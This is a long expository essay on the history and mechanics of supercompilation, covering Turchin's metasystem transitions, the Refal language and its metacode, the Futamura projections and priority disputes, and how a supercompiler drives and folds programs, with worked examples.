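# Supercompilation and self-applicable program transformation as metasystem transitions in computing

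## Programs that work on programs, and Turchin's idea of a metasystem transition

Program transformation is the part of computer science that deals with programs that take programs as input and produce programs as output. Compilers are the most familiar example. A supercompiler is more ambitious. It runs a program on partly unknown input, follows the courses the computation could take, and uses what it finds to build a new and preferably faster program. Valentin Turchin, a physicist who turned to computer science, began work on supercompilation in Moscow in the early 1970s and continued it at the City College of New York. The work grew out of his theory of evolution, in which development of any kind advances when a new level of control arises over existing systems. Turchin called such a step a metasystem transition, and he wanted computers to make these steps themselves, one on top of another.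 The most direct way to try this is self-application, in which a program transformer is given a copy of itself to transform.

### Interpreters, compilers and specializers

A program is a text, so another program can take it as input. Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, make this precise by using a single set of data values, the nested lists of the programming language Lisp, and treating every program text as one of these lists. Here run(p, d) denotes the result of running program p on data d, as distinct from p itself, which is only a list.

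An interpreter is a program that runs other programs by reading their text and carrying out each instruction. It has two inputs, a program p and the data d for p, and it is correct if for every p and d

run(int, (p, d)) = run(p, d).

A compiler takes p alone and translates it into another language, usually one closer to the machine. The translation has to behave as p does:

run(run(comp, p), d) = run(p, d).

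Each program in these equations runs in its own language. The nested "run" marks the difference between an interpreter, which does everything in one stage, and a compiler, which produces a program in one stage and leaves the data for the next.

Interpreters are shorter and easier to write than compilers, but slow because they spend time taking the program text apart and looking up its variables. Jones and colleagues count the steps for a tiny interpreter of arithmetic expressions. Evaluating x + 2y directly takes 5 steps, one for each constant, variable and operation. The interpreter takes 23 by their formula. They cite slowdowns of 3 to 200 times for realistic languages, and these factors multiply when one interpreter runs another.

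A specializer, or partial evaluator, takes a program p of two inputs together with a value a for one of them. It returns a program that needs only the other input, b:

run(run(spec, (p, a)), b) = run(p, (a, b)).

The specializer executes the steps of p that depend only on a and writes out code for the rest. The program it returns is called the residual program.

### A power function specialized to n = 5

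Jones and colleagues illustrate this with a program that raises x to the power n. At each call it tests first whether n is 0 and, if not, whether n is even, and then follows one of three rules:

```
f(0, x) = 1
f(n, x) = f(n/2, x)^2      for even n above 0
f(n, x) = x * f(n-1, x)    for odd n
```

Suppose that n is 5 and x is still unknown. A specializer can settle every test in the program, because both tests look only at n. It can therefore replace each call by the branch that the call would have taken:

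| Call | Is n = 0? | Is n even? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(5, x) | no | no | x * f(4, x) |
| f(4, x) | no | yes | f(2, x)^2 |
| f(2, x) | no | yes | f(1, x)^2 |
| f(1, x) | no | no | x * f(0, x) |
| f(0, x) | yes | not reached | 1 |

Putting the replacements together, and simplifying x * 1 to x, gives the residual program

```
f5(x) = x * ((x^2)^2)
```

Five tests for zero are gone, along with four tests for evenness, four calculations on n and all the recursive calls. Only two squarings and one multiplication remain. For x = 3 they give 9, then 81, then 243, which is 3 to the fifth power.

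The gain depends on which input is known. If x is 5 and n is unknown, the specializer cannot settle any test in advance and can do little more than replace x with 5. If it kept unfolding calls to try to reach n = 0, it would never stop. In more complicated cases than n = 5, a specializer also has to keep some calls and produce several versions of the same function, one for each set of known values it encounters.

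Specialization also takes time, but it is worthwhile when one input changes less often than the other, because the same residual program can then be run many times. Jones and colleagues mention ray tracing, a computer graphics method that follows the paths of light through a scene. A ray tracer specialized to one scene can trace any number of rays through it faster than the general program can. Sometimes specializing a program and running the result is faster than running the original, even for a single run.

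### What Kleene's theorem guarantees

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that specialization is always possible, long before anyone built a practical specializer. According to his s-m-n theorem, for any program with m + n inputs and any values for the first m, there is a program of the remaining n inputs that gives the same results. One computable procedure finds it in every case. When m and n are both 1, this is the specializer equation above. The course notes *Kleene’s S-m-n theorem* cover the two extremes: if none of the input is known, the procedure can return the original program, and if all of it is known, the residual program can be one that only returns the answer.

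Nothing in the theorem makes the residual program fast. For the power function, this would satisfy it:

```
g(x) = f(5, x)
```

with the whole text of f attached. Every test and every call is still there, and g has added one more call. Kleene's own construction gave programs slower than the originals, as Jones and colleagues point out, which did not matter to him, since he was studying what can be computed at all. They describe partial evaluation as the search for efficient implementations of his theorem. Turchin, in *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986), starts from the same gap. For a mathematician, f with one input fixed and a new function g that always agrees with it are the same function. For a computer scientist they can be two different algorithms, and one may be much better.

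A specializer is itself a program with two inputs, so Kleene's theorem also applies to it and to any program placed above it. In theory, a tower of such programs can therefore have any height, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a higher tower yields better programs than a lower one.

### A new level of control

Turchin's general notion applies to much more than programs. When copies of a system S, perhaps with variations, are joined into a larger system S′ that also contains a mechanism governing them, Turchin calls S′ a metasystem relative to S and its creation a metasystem transition. Klyuchnikov and Romanenko's *Towards Higher-Level Supercompilation* quotes his wording for computer science, in which the added mechanism "examines, controls, modifies and reproduces" the systems beneath it. A specializer fits this description closely, since it reads the text of p, selects which of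 p's steps to execute now, and writes out an altered version.

A specializer working on the power function governs only one program, but Turchin's definition of a metasystem transition allows for this. *The Metasystem Transition*, a page he wrote with Cliff Joslyn for the cybernetic philosophy project Principia Cybernetica Web, defines the scale of a transition as the number of systems brought together, and the smallest scale is one. The definition is therefore very broad. A thermostat fitted to a heater would seem to qualify, so calling something a metasystem transition explains little by itself.

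In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin presented the large steps of biological and cultural evolution as metasystem transitions, each of which brings the highest existing activity under control. In his account, movement is control of position, the simple reflex is control of movement, and later steps lead through learning and human thought to culture.

Turchin and Joslyn read the history of computing in the same way. In a mechanical calculator, the highest level of control is the execution of the four arithmetic operations. John von Neumann's idea of storing programs as data added a second level, a program that determines which operations the hardware executes and when. Fortran, which they name as the first machine-independent programming language, added a third, because the user's program no longer controls the machine directly. A translator converts it into a machine program.

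Adding a translator counts as a metasystem transition under the definition on Principia Cybernetica Web, which includes control over the production of the lower systems as well as over their behaviour. Production matters here because a translator has usually finished its work before the translated program starts, so it does not control the program as it runs, in the way that a program controls arithmetic. People designed the stored-program computer and wrote the Fortran translator, but Turchin wanted the next such transition to happen inside the machine.

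For this he needed a notation. Turchin (1993), in *Program transformation with metasystem transitions*, writes S2 > S1 when S2 is a metasystem with respect to S1, that is, when S2 examines, controls and manipulates it. The sign has nothing to do with size. A function F working on data D gives F > D. A supercompiler Scp that works on the function gives

Scp > F > D.

In the power example, F is the program f, and D is the pair of numbers n and x. The program determines everything that happens to the numbers, which can influence it only through its two tests. Each further transition adds a term to the chain.

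### The stairway and the branching level

Turchin expected the great gains to come from repetition. In *From Step to Step*, a chapter of the 1977 book, he describes a small child at the foot of a giant staircase. For years the steps are too high for the child to climb. Once the child manages one step, the child can climb the whole staircase, because every step is like the one before. Turchin called this the stairway effect. His historical example is toolmaking. People who have made a tool B for working on objects A think of making a tool C for making better tools of type B, then a tool D for improving C, and so on.

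The effect depends on a broader system that persists through the series and keeps making the next transition possible. Turchin called this an ultrametasystem. In toolmaking, it is the system of production, with human beings as its permanent driving force. For programs, he hoped that a suitable language could largely fill this role. He explained in 1986 that he had designed his own language, Refal, so that a computer could carry out metasystem transitions and repeat them automatically.

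The staircase picture assumes that the steps are equally high and that each is worth climbing, neither of which is obvious for programs. Suppose every new level is an ordinary interpreter that slows the level below it by a factor of ten, a typical figure for simple interpreters according to Jones and colleagues. Three levels then slow the program by a factor of a thousand. Turchin noted this problem in expert systems, which are programs that answer questions by applying rules to stored knowledge. He wrote that rules about rules would slow such a system exponentially as the levels rose. His remedy was supercompilation. Once the rules of one level are fixed, a supercompiler can specialize the program that applies them, which should remove most of the time spent interpreting them. The removal of tests and calls described earlier therefore matters here, because without good specialization a program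 with several levels is too slow to use.

Another of Turchin's general rules is that once a new level of control exists, the systems directly under it, which form the penultimate level, multiply and become more varied. He set this out with Francis Heylighen and Joslyn in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*. Extra varieties are of little use until there is a mechanism to coordinate them. After that, the more varieties there are, the more useful it is to refine the mechanism. Growth therefore reinforces itself for a time, then slows as a new balance sets in. Their examples include the nucleotides of the genetic code, whose chains grew to many thousands of units once the coding principle was in place, and the cells of multicellular organisms.

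Applied to computing, the rule loosely predicts that a translator should lead to many programs in its language, and that a program that produces compilers should lead to many compilers. The prediction has no number or date attached, but it would fail if a new level arose and left the level beneath it much as it was. Klimov (2024), in *V.F. Turchin's Scientific Legacy and his Cybernetic Foundation of Mathematics*, adds that the level below the multiplying one becomes stable, a refinement he does not find in Turchin.

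Klimov also reports from memory Turchin's view that a philosophy gains acceptance only by producing concrete scientific results. Klimov counts Refal and supercompilation among the results meant to win acceptance for the theory of metasystem transitions. The programming work therefore had to be useful in its own right, and it was also evidence for a theory about how complexity arises.

Turchin stated the connection most boldly in the 1993 paper, where he wrote that the stairway effect is the essence of evolution and that mechanical intelligence therefore requires the ability to make repeated metasystem transitions in the machine. He claimed that these transitions are necessary, not that enough of them would produce intelligence, and he based the claim on his theory of evolution rather than on an experiment. He worked out the paper's example transformations by hand, and his conclusions left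 open how much a further level would add to the power of the method.

A test of the claim on programs has to distinguish whether a transition can be repeated from whether repeating it is useful. A program transformer might accept its own text as input, then the text of the result, for any number of rounds, yet produce nothing after the second round that the first two had not already made possible. This would be a stairway in Turchin's formal sense, but it would hardly be what he had in mind.

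## Refal and the discovery that interpreters can become compilers, 1966 to 1980

A program can examine and rewrite other programs only if its language can represent them as data. Turchin conceived Refal (short for "recursive functions algorithmic language") in 1966, while at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, and an efficient implementation was running by 1968. He intended it as a metalanguage, a language for defining other languages and for writing programs that work on programs. Klimov (2022), in *Why are partial evaluation and supercompilation still not widely used in practice?*, quotes him as saying in 1971 that people must learn to manipulate programs "like we manipulate numbers in Fortran".

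During the 1970s this work led Turchin to discover that a specializer can turn an interpreter into a compiler, provided the specializer can also process its own text. Yoshihiko Futamura, a researcher at Hitachi in Tokyo, had reached the same result a few years earlier.

### The Refal machine

Refal has one kind of data, the expression. An expression is a string of symbols, such as letters and digits, in which parentheses can group parts together. Angle brackets mark a part that the machine still has to compute. Turchin calls an expression passive if it has no angle brackets and active if it has some. A passive expression is an object, whereas an active one stands for a process. Programs also contain variables: `s.x` stands for any single symbol and `e.x` for any expression, including an empty one. (The dots come from later versions of the language, and spaces have no meaning in the examples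 below.)

Turchin defined what Refal programs mean by describing an abstract machine with two stores. The program field holds the program, which stays the same throughout a run. The view field holds the expression on which the machine is working, and this expression has no variables in it. A program is a list of sentences, each with a pattern on the left and a replacement on the right. One step of the machine goes like this:

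1. If the view field has no angle brackets, the machine stops, and the view field holds the result.
2. Otherwise the machine selects the leftmost active term that has no other active term inside it.
3. It compares this term with the left sides of the sentences, in order, until one of them matches. The match gives each variable in the pattern a value.
4. It puts these values into the right side of the sentence and replaces the active term with the outcome.

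Turchin's example is addition in a unary notation, where 0 stands for zero, 01 for one, 011 for two and so on. Two sentences are enough:

```
<+ (e.x) 0>     = e.x
<+ (e.x) e.y 1> = <+ (e.x) e.y> 1
```

According to the first sentence, adding zero changes nothing. The second applies if the second number ends in 1. It moves that 1 outside the angle brackets and leaves the rest of the sum for later. To add one and two, the user puts `<+ (01) 011>` into the view field:

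| View field | Matching sentence | Values of the variables |
|---|---|---|
| `<+ (01) 011>` | second | e.x = 01, e.y = 01 |
| `<+ (01) 01> 1` | second | e.x = 01, e.y = 0 |
| `<+ (01) 0> 11` | first | e.x = 01 |
| `0111` | none needed | the machine stops |

The result is three. In the first step, the machine matches `+ (01) 011` with the second pattern by working inwards from both ends. The plus signs match on the left and the 1s match on the right. The contents of the parentheses become the value of e.x, and the remaining symbols become the value of e.y. In strict Refal, the form that Turchin's supercompiler requires, a pattern can have only one e-variable at each level of parentheses and cannot repeat it, so there is never more than one way to match. If the second number were missing, as in `<+ (01)>`, neither sentence would match, and the machine would reach what Turchin calls an abnormal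 stop.

Everything about the computation is visible in the view field. Refal has no global variables, and unfinished calls stay in the expression itself. A description of many computations at once therefore looks much like a description of one. The expression `<+ (e.1) 011>` covers the addition of two to any number at all, and it goes through the same steps as before:

```
<+ (e.1) 011>
<+ (e.1) 01> 1
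<+ (e.1) 0> 11
e.1 11
```

The last line is a residual program that adds two by writing 11 after a number, without any calls. Turchin called an expression like `<+ (e.1) 011>`, which describes a set of states, a configuration. If the second number is unknown instead of the first, nobody can tell in advance which sentence applies. Following both possibilities is called driving, which became the central operation of the supercompiler.

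Turchin believed that Refal suited this work better than any other language. A Refal program can take symbols from either end of an expression, as the addition program does, whereas a Lisp program has to work through a list from the left. He conceded that such comparisons are very subjective, and later work gives some reason to doubt his. In *A Roadmap to Metacomputation by Supercompilation* (1996), Glück and Sørensen trace Refal to Markov algorithms, a mathematical model of computation by repeated replacement in strings. They define a supercompiler for a small functional language with simpler data and find that its operations become considerably simpler too. Because Refal's strings are less restricted, two patterns do not always have a single most general expression that fits both, so a Refal supercompiler needs a more elaborate matching algorithm.

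### Metacode

A Refal program that studies an expression, perhaps to find a shorter way of computing it, needs a passive copy that records where the angle brackets and variables were. If the program were passed `<+ (01) 011>` as ordinary input, it would receive only 0111, because the machine computes inner terms first and would carry out the addition. The program could not receive `<+ (e.1) 011>` at all, because the view field cannot contain variables.

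Turchin called an encoding that makes such copies a metacode. It turns every expression into a passive one without variables. If μA is the encoded form of A, a metacode has to meet two requirements:

μ(AB) = μA μB

if A ≠ B, then μA ≠ μB

The first lets a program encode or decode an expression piece by piece, keeping the pieces in order. The second makes decoding possible by ensuring that no two expressions share a code.

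For Refal, Turchin reserved the asterisk:

| Original | Encoded |
|---|---|
| `s.1` | `*S1` |
| `e.1` | `*E1` |
| `< >` | `*( )` |
| `*` | `*V` |
| parentheses and all other symbols | unchanged |

Thus `<F e.1 (<G s.X>)>` becomes `*(F *E1 (*(G *SX)))`, which the machine leaves alone because it contains no angle brackets.

The awkward entry is the one for the asterisk. Plain data, meaning passive expressions without variables, needs no protection from the machine, so ideally a metacode would leave all of it unchanged. Turchin gave a short proof that none can. Assume that μ does leave all plain data unchanged, and let E be an expression that contains a variable. Its code μE is plain data, so encoding it again has no effect:

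μ(μE) = μE

E and μE therefore have the same code. But they are different expressions, since E contains a variable and μE does not, so μ breaks the second requirement.

If Refal's metacode left the asterisk unchanged, the variable `e.1` and the three plain symbols `*E1` would both have the code `*E1`, and a program decoding it could not determine which was the original.

The best that anyone can do, Turchin concluded, is to keep the changes to plain data small. This becomes important once levels start to accumulate, because a program at the second level has to encode an expression that already contains encoded material. Encoding the variable `e.1` again and again gives

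```
*E1,  *VE1,  *VVE1,  *VVVE1, ...
```

with one more V at each level. The growth is slow, but a careless choice would have made it fast. If the code for an asterisk were two asterisks, their number would double every time. After ten encodings the variable would have 512 asterisks in front of it, compared with one asterisk and nine Vs in Turchin's version.

### From an interpreter to a compiler generator

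Futamura came to the subject from a more practical direction. *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process* (Futamura 1999), a revised reprint of his 1971 article, distinguishes two ways of defining a programming language: describing a translator into a language that people already understand, and describing an interpreter. Writing a translator requires separating what happens during translation from what happens when the translated program runs, a distinction that beginners find very difficult and that someone writing an interpreter can ignore. Compiler generators of the time required a description of a translator, but Futamura wanted to generate a compiler from the description of an interpreter, which is easier to write.

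His method was partial evaluation, and he worked out when it pays. Take the function

f(x, y) = x(x² + x + y + 1) + y²

and suppose that x is always 1. Each value of y costs four additions and three multiplications. The residual program computes 1 × (3 + y) + y × y, which costs two of each. If a and m are the times for an addition and a multiplication, and k is the time needed to specialize f, then specialization saves time over n values of y if

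k < (2a + m)n.

In this example k is larger than 2a + m, because the specializer must compute x² + x + 1 and perform other operations of its own. Specialization therefore cannot reduce the total work for a single value of y, but it can for several.

The step from here to compilers takes only a few lines of algebra. Glück, in *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?* (2009), derives all three projections by repeating one operation. He writes ⟦p⟧ d for run(p, d). With s for the specializer and r for the residual program, the specializer equation from earlier becomes

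⟦s⟧(p, x) = r, where ⟦r⟧ y = ⟦p⟧(x, y).

Each repetition starts with a program that runs on two inputs. Given that program and its first input, s produces a program that takes the second input.

Start with an interpreter int that runs a program p on data d:

⟦int⟧(p, d) = out

Here the interpreter is the program, p is its first input and d its second. Fixing int and p and leaving d open gives

⟦s⟧(int, p) = target, where ⟦target⟧ d = out.

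This is the first Futamura projection. The target program does the same as p, but in the language that s produces. If int is a Refal program that interprets Fortran, then p is a Fortran program and target is a Refal program. A good specializer has compiled p, because target no longer has to analyze the text of p when it runs.

The computation ⟦s⟧(int, p) is itself a program running on two inputs. This time s is the program, int is the first input and p is the second. The same operation therefore applies to it, with s and int fixed and p left open:

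⟦s⟧(s, int) = comp, where ⟦comp⟧ p = target.

In this second projection, the s on the left is running, while the s in parentheses is the program text it specializes. The result is a compiler, because it takes any program p in the interpreted language and returns a compiled version of it.

A program can be run on its own text without logical contradiction. *The Genesis of Mix* (Sestoft and Søndergaard, 2024) considers a program M that runs its input P on P's own text, then outputs 1 if the result is 0, and 0 otherwise. If M finished when run on itself, it would have to output 0 exactly when it outputs 1, but the run never finishes, so M outputs nothing. A specializer applied to itself may also fail to finish, which is a practical difficulty rather than a logical one.

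Finally, ⟦s⟧(s, int) is again a program running on two inputs. Fixing both copies of s and leaving int open gives the third projection:

⟦s⟧(s, s) = cogen, where ⟦cogen⟧ int = comp.

This program is a compiler generator. It takes any interpreter written in the language that s processes and returns a compiler for the language that the interpreter implements, so no one has to write a translator.

Turchin's sign > for "examines, controls and manipulates" can be added to each line:

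| Computation | Fixed | Open | Product | Levels of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟦int⟧(p, d) | int, p and d | nothing | the result of p | int > p > d |
| ⟦s⟧(int, p) | int and p | d | a compiled program | s > int > p |
| ⟦s⟧(s, int) | s and int | p | a compiler | s > s > int |
| ⟦s⟧(s, s) | s and s | int | a compiler generator | s > s > s |

These equations hold for any correct specializer, even a poor one. One that only substitutes the known values, like the trivial solution to Kleene's theorem, would "compile" p by attaching it to the complete interpreter, and the compiler it produced would do the same to any program it was given. Futamura therefore wanted a specializer to do as much as possible of the computation that depends only on known values, while avoiding work that the original program would never have reached. These aims can conflict when a test depends on unknown data, because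 a specializer that explores both branches may spend a long time, or forever, on one that no actual run would take.

Futamura's algorithm kept a list of the points it had visited in the program and the known values at each. If it reached the same point again with the same values, it wrote a jump back to the code it had already produced. A loop in p could thus become a loop in the target program, and specialization could end. If the known values kept changing, the algorithm never stopped.

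Futamura implemented a specializer close to this in Lisp and applied it to an interpreter for loops, assignments and jumps. Given a short program that reverses a list, it produced nine equations, four of which only called another equation. The specializer had compiled the flow of control, so the jumps were gone, but the residual program still passed expressions such as "is U empty?" to the Lisp evaluator while it ran. Futamura described the method as "still in the conceptual stage", and he had no condition that guaranteed the specializer would stop.

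### Why Turchin saw metasystem transitions here

Futamura saw the equations as a way to obtain compilers. Klimov reports that Turchin published them in 1977 as three "metasystem transition schemes". In each scheme, a higher-level program operates on what had been the controlling activity. An interpreter controls the program p, and in the first projection a specializer s controls the interpreter. In the second, another copy of s examines and rewrites the specialization of interpreters. In the third, a copy of s does the same to the specialization of specializers.

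Turchin insisted on writing the supercompiler in the language that it transforms. The metasystem could then be a copy of the system it transforms, with the same program at every level. A specializer written in another language could still compile p, but it could not take its own text as input, so the series would end after one transition. In Refal, each further transition also involves encoding the call beneath it, including any parts already in metacode, so Turchin needed a metacode that he could apply repeatedly.

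Glück likewise treats his repeated operation as one instance of Turchin's general metasystem transition schemes, with a fixed pattern and a particular program, s, at the controlling level. The operation can be repeated without limit, so it fits the formal description of the stairway effect, although a fourth application with the same s only returns the same compiler generator. Klimov regards the third projection as a large-scale metasystem transition. According to him, Turchin inferred from his theory of evolution that a burst of new program analyses and transformations would follow.

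The speedups from the three projections apply to different tasks, so they do not multiply. The compiled program is the same whether it comes from ⟦s⟧(int, p) or ⟦comp⟧ p, and the compiler is the same whether it comes from ⟦s⟧(s, int) or ⟦cogen⟧ int. Only the time needed to produce them can change. Pavlovic (2022), in *Programs as Diagrams*, writes that if each projection brings a tenfold speedup, applying all three gives a thousandfold one. That would follow if all three sped up the same task.

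Suppose int takes 10 seconds to run p, specializing int to p takes 10 minutes, and specializing s to int takes 10 hours. If each projection gives a tenfold speedup, the compiled program runs in 1 second, the compiler produces it in 1 minute, and the compiler generator produces the compiler in 1 hour. Someone who only runs p saves 9 seconds per run, and further levels would not increase that saving. The second projection is useful to people who compile many programs in one language, and the third to people who need compilers for many languages.

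### Generating extensions

The same derivation works if int is replaced by any program p that takes two inputs. In the mid-1970s Andrei Ershov, a computer scientist in Novosibirsk who worked on what he called mixed computation, introduced the term generating extension for the program that ⟦s⟧(s, p) produces. Given the first input of p, the generating extension outputs the corresponding residual program. If p is an interpreter, its generating extension is a compiler.

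For the power function f(n, x) from earlier, a good generating extension would look roughly like this, with quotation marks around the text that it writes out:

```
gen(0) = "1"
gen(n) = "(" gen(n/2) ")^2"    for even n above 0
gen(n) = "x * " gen(n-1)       for odd n
```

For n = 5, gen writes `x * ((x * 1)^2)^2`, which is the earlier residual program with a needless multiplication by 1. It performs the tests on n as it runs, and the operations on x appear only in its output. It no longer contains a general specializer, because the outer s already determined, while producing gen, which parts of f to execute immediately and which to write out.

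Glück gives two more examples of generating extensions. The generating extension of a text-search program turns each pattern into a program that searches only for that pattern, and that of a general parser turns each grammar into a parser for that grammar alone. Ershov thought the same technique could cover nearly any adaptation of a universal component to fixed circumstances, such as particular hardware or the size of a problem. The gain depends on how much of the work involves only the fixed part. A search program that spent nearly all its time reading the text would gain little from fixing the pattern.

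Turchin had a more ambitious use in mind. In 1972 he had considered a general method for solving equations, which takes the definition of the relation to be solved as its first input. Fixing this input to a + x = b, for binary numbers, leaves a program that finds x from a and b. He reported that supercompilation turns the general method into the ordinary bit-by-bit procedure for subtraction. The definition describes only addition, so the subtraction procedure is new in a way that a compiled program is not, and Turchin later called supercompilation the "creation of algorithms". However, the general method could already find x, and supercompilation only made it more efficient.

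### Who discovered the projections

Several people found some or all of these equations during the 1970s, and later accounts do not agree about the order. The history by Sestoft and Søndergaard, together with the recollections of Turchin and Klimov, gives the following sequence:

| Year | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Futamura's article | the first and second projections |
| 1972 | Turchin's conference paper, in Russian | driving and other transformations needed for supercompilation |
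| 1973 | an internal report by Futamura | the third projection |
| 1976 | an article by Beckman and colleagues in Sweden | all three projections |
| 1977 | *Basic Refal and its Implementation on Computers*, in Russian | Turchin's three metasystem transition schemes |
| 1980 | a short paper by Ershov, in Japanese | the name "Futamura's projections" |

Futamura was therefore the first to discover that a specializer can turn an interpreter into a compiler. Turchin, who had no reason to concede priority if he could have claimed it, agreed. In 1986 he wrote that Futamura had been first and that he himself had rediscovered the idea independently "several years later", when he also noticed that the same method could produce a compiler generator.

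There is also good evidence that Turchin made the discovery independently. Sestoft and Søndergaard found no reference to Futamura or to Beckman and colleagues in Turchin's 1977 text, and Klimov recalls that the Russian group learned of Futamura's work only around 1980. As one of Turchin's co-authors, Klimov is not a neutral witness, but his recollection fits the missing references. Glück, who had no part in these events, also describes the discoveries as independent.

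The third projection is harder to credit to one person. Futamura had it by 1973, but only in an internal report, which he described in a 1999 interview. The first work in the table to present it publicly was the article by Beckman and colleagues, who worked on Lisp at Linköping University. They mentioned Futamura's article very briefly and did not connect it with self-application, possibly because compilers were not their main interest. Turchin's version appeared a year later.

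Neither Turchin's 1972 paper nor his teaching is evidence that he had the three schemes earlier. The paper dealt with the transformations that a supercompiler performs. In 1974 and 1975 he taught the core ideas of supercompilation to a group of students in Moscow, but Klimov's list of topics includes driving and termination and not the three schemes.

These seminars help explain why readers abroad heard of the work so late. Turchin, a political dissident, lost his post at the Keldysh Institute in 1974 and had to emigrate in 1977, the year the Russian book on Refal came out without the names of its seven authors. He first described the supercompiler in English in 1979 and gave a systematic description in 1980, when Futamura's article had already been in print for most of a decade.

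Ershov did the most to make the idea known. As students in Copenhagen in the early 1980s, Sestoft and Søndergaard first encountered Futamura's ideas in Ershov's writings, and Ershov's name for them, "Futamura projections", has lasted. Klimov prefers "Futamura-Turchin Projections", which is reasonable for the set of three, though by the same standard the name should also credit Beckman and colleagues.

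Some later texts put Turchin or Ershov before Futamura. Pavlovic writes that Turchin explored the idea first and Futamura reached it independently "much later", probably because his bibliography lists Turchin's 1986 paper and only the 1999 reprint of Futamura's article. *The magic mix*, an introduction to specializers on Dartmouth College's computer science site, has Ershov explaining compilation as partial evaluation in the mid-1960s, before Futamura. Klimov dates the start of Ershov's work on specialization to the mid-1970s. Partial evaluation does go back to the 1960s, when Lionello Lombardi and Bertram Raphael advocated and implemented it for Lisp programs. Futamura cited Lombardi, acknowledged that the concept was not new, and claimed only to have been the first to use it to generate compilers.

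By 1980 all three equations were in print in English, but no one had yet obtained a useful compiler by running a specializer on its own text. Beckman and colleagues understood what kind of program ⟦s⟧(s, s) would produce and wanted one for their work in Lisp, so they wrote it by hand.

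## How a supercompiler works, 1972 to 1996

The Futamura projections hold for any specializer, but they don't show how to build a good one. Turchin's answer was the supercompiler, which he described in his 1986 paper. A supercompiler can specialize programs, but it can also improve a program when every input is unknown, for example by merging two passes over a string into one.

Turchin explained that the supercompiler gets its name because it supervises the running of a program and compiles a new program from what it finds. It never alters the original program, and it discards it once the new one no longer needs it. He compared this with science, in which people observe phenomena, generalize from them and build a self-sufficient model.

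### From a running program to a graph

A run is a single sequence of states when all the inputs are known. If some are unknown, the supercompiler works with configurations, which are sets of states that the language has an expression for. For example, if a language has a variable that stands for any decimal digit, the ten digits together form a configuration. The set containing only 0 and 5 is not a configuration unless the language also has a variable with exactly those two values.

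The method has six parts:

1. **Start** with a configuration that describes the call to be improved, such as `<F e.x>`.
2. **Drive** the configuration by carrying out one step of the program on it. If the step depends on an unknown value, make a branch for each case, label the branch with its condition, and replace the variable in that branch by what the condition reveals about it.
3. **Fold** where possible. If a new configuration is a case of an earlier one on the same path, draw an arrow back to the earlier one and stop work on that branch.
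4. **Whistle** if a new configuration is not a case of an earlier one but resembles it so closely that driving might never end.
5. **Generalize** after a whistle. Replace the parts in which the two configurations differ by variables, put the result in place of the earlier configuration, discard everything that grew from it, and drive again from there.
6. **Read off the program** when every branch ends in a result or an arrow back. Each configuration with an arrow leading to it becomes a function, its variables become the function's arguments, and each path out of it becomes a sentence.

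Turchin called a finished graph "self-sufficient" and the configurations that survive as functions "basic". The terms "whistle" and "folding" became common later, but the method has kept the same basic structure. Klimov and Romanenko (2018), in *Supercompilation*, still introduce it through driving, generalization and looping back.

Driving in Refal has to follow the order of the sentences, because the machine uses the first one that matches. The supercompiler therefore takes the sentences in turn, works out which values of the variables would make each one match, and keeps the branches in the same order. If a sentence matches for all values of the variables, the later sentences can never apply, so the supercompiler creates no branches for them.

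### Two passes become one

Turchin's standard example changes every a in a string into b, and then every b into c. The strings here consist only of a's, and `[]` marks the empty string:

```
<F e.x>     = <Fb <Fa e.x>>

<Fa a e.x>  = b <Fa e.x>
<Fa []>     = []

<Fb b e.x>  = c <Fb e.x>
<Fb []>     = []
```

The Refal machine computes inner calls first. Given aa, it finishes Fa, which leaves `<Fb bb>`, and then runs Fb, which produces cc. For a string of n letters, it takes one step for F, n + 1 for Fa and n + 1 for Fb, or 2n + 3 in total. It also builds a string of b's that is used only as input to Fb.

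The supercompiler drives in the opposite order. It begins with the outermost call and moves inward only when the outer call cannot take a step:

| Number | Configuration | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| [1] | `<F e.x>` | F has only one sentence, so this leads to [2] whatever e.x is. |
| [2] | `<Fb <Fa e.x>>` | Fb cannot move until its argument has a first letter or turns out to be empty. Fa moves instead, and its step depends on e.x. |
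| [3] | `<Fb b <Fa e.x>>` | Fb now has a first letter and can move, although Fa has not finished. |

Driving [2] produces two branches. If e.x begins with a, Fa puts out a b and the result is [3], where e.x now stands for the rest of the string. If e.x is empty, Fa returns the empty string, and so does Fb. From [3], Fb turns the b into c, which gives

```
c <Fb <Fa e.x>>
```

The part after the c is configuration [2] again, so the supercompiler folds. The whole graph is

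```
[1]  -->  [2]
[2]  -- e.x = a e.x -->  [3]  -->  c [2]
[2]  -- e.x = []    -->  []
```

Every branch now ends in a result or in a return to [2]. Configurations [1] and [3] each lead to one successor without any test, so the new program can skip them. Turchin called such configurations transient. Only [2] has to become a function, and since F leads straight to it, it can take over the name F:

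```
<F a e.x> = c <F e.x>
<F []>    = []
```

The new program needs n + 1 steps for n letters and never builds the string of b's. It saves steps by eliminating each letter that one function wrote and the other immediately read, so no input had to be known in advance.

A language with lazy evaluation, which computes inner calls only as far as outer ones need them, would also interleave Fa and Fb, but it would spend time at every step determining which call to work on. The supercompiler determines this once, and the resulting program runs on the ordinary inner-first machine.

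In the 1986 paper the same example allows other letters too. Fa changes only a, and Fb changes only b. Driving then needs an extra branch, because a letter that is not an a might still be a b. The supercompiler that Turchin's group had built at City College produced a one-pass program that turns both a and b into c and copies any other letter.

### Moving forward in time

Most program transformation systems of the period applied rules that replace a piece of a program with an equivalent piece. Rod Burstall and John Darlington in Edinburgh had devised the best-known set. Their unfold rule replaces a function call with the function's body, and their fold rule replaces an instance of that body with a call. Some systems had hundreds of rules supplied by their users. With so many rules, the main difficulty was knowing which one to apply and where.

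Turchin acknowledged that driving resembles unfolding and that looping back resembles folding. His objection was that an equation can be used in both directions. A rule-based system may use

```
<Fa a e.x> = b <Fa e.x>
```

from left to right, as the machine does, or from right to left, which turns `b <Fa e.x>` back into `<Fa a e.x>`. A supercompiler only ever uses it from left to right. It is, he wrote, "always moving in the direction of time, and never against it". In the two-pass example, there was no search for a useful sequence of rules. Configuration [2] followed [1] and [3] followed [2] because the program would have run that way, and the arrow back joined two configurations that forward steps had reached.

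*A positive supercompiler* (Sørensen, Glück and Jones, 1996) treats supercompilation as an automatic way of applying Burstall and Darlington's rules, which is the description Turchin wanted to avoid. I think both views are defensible.

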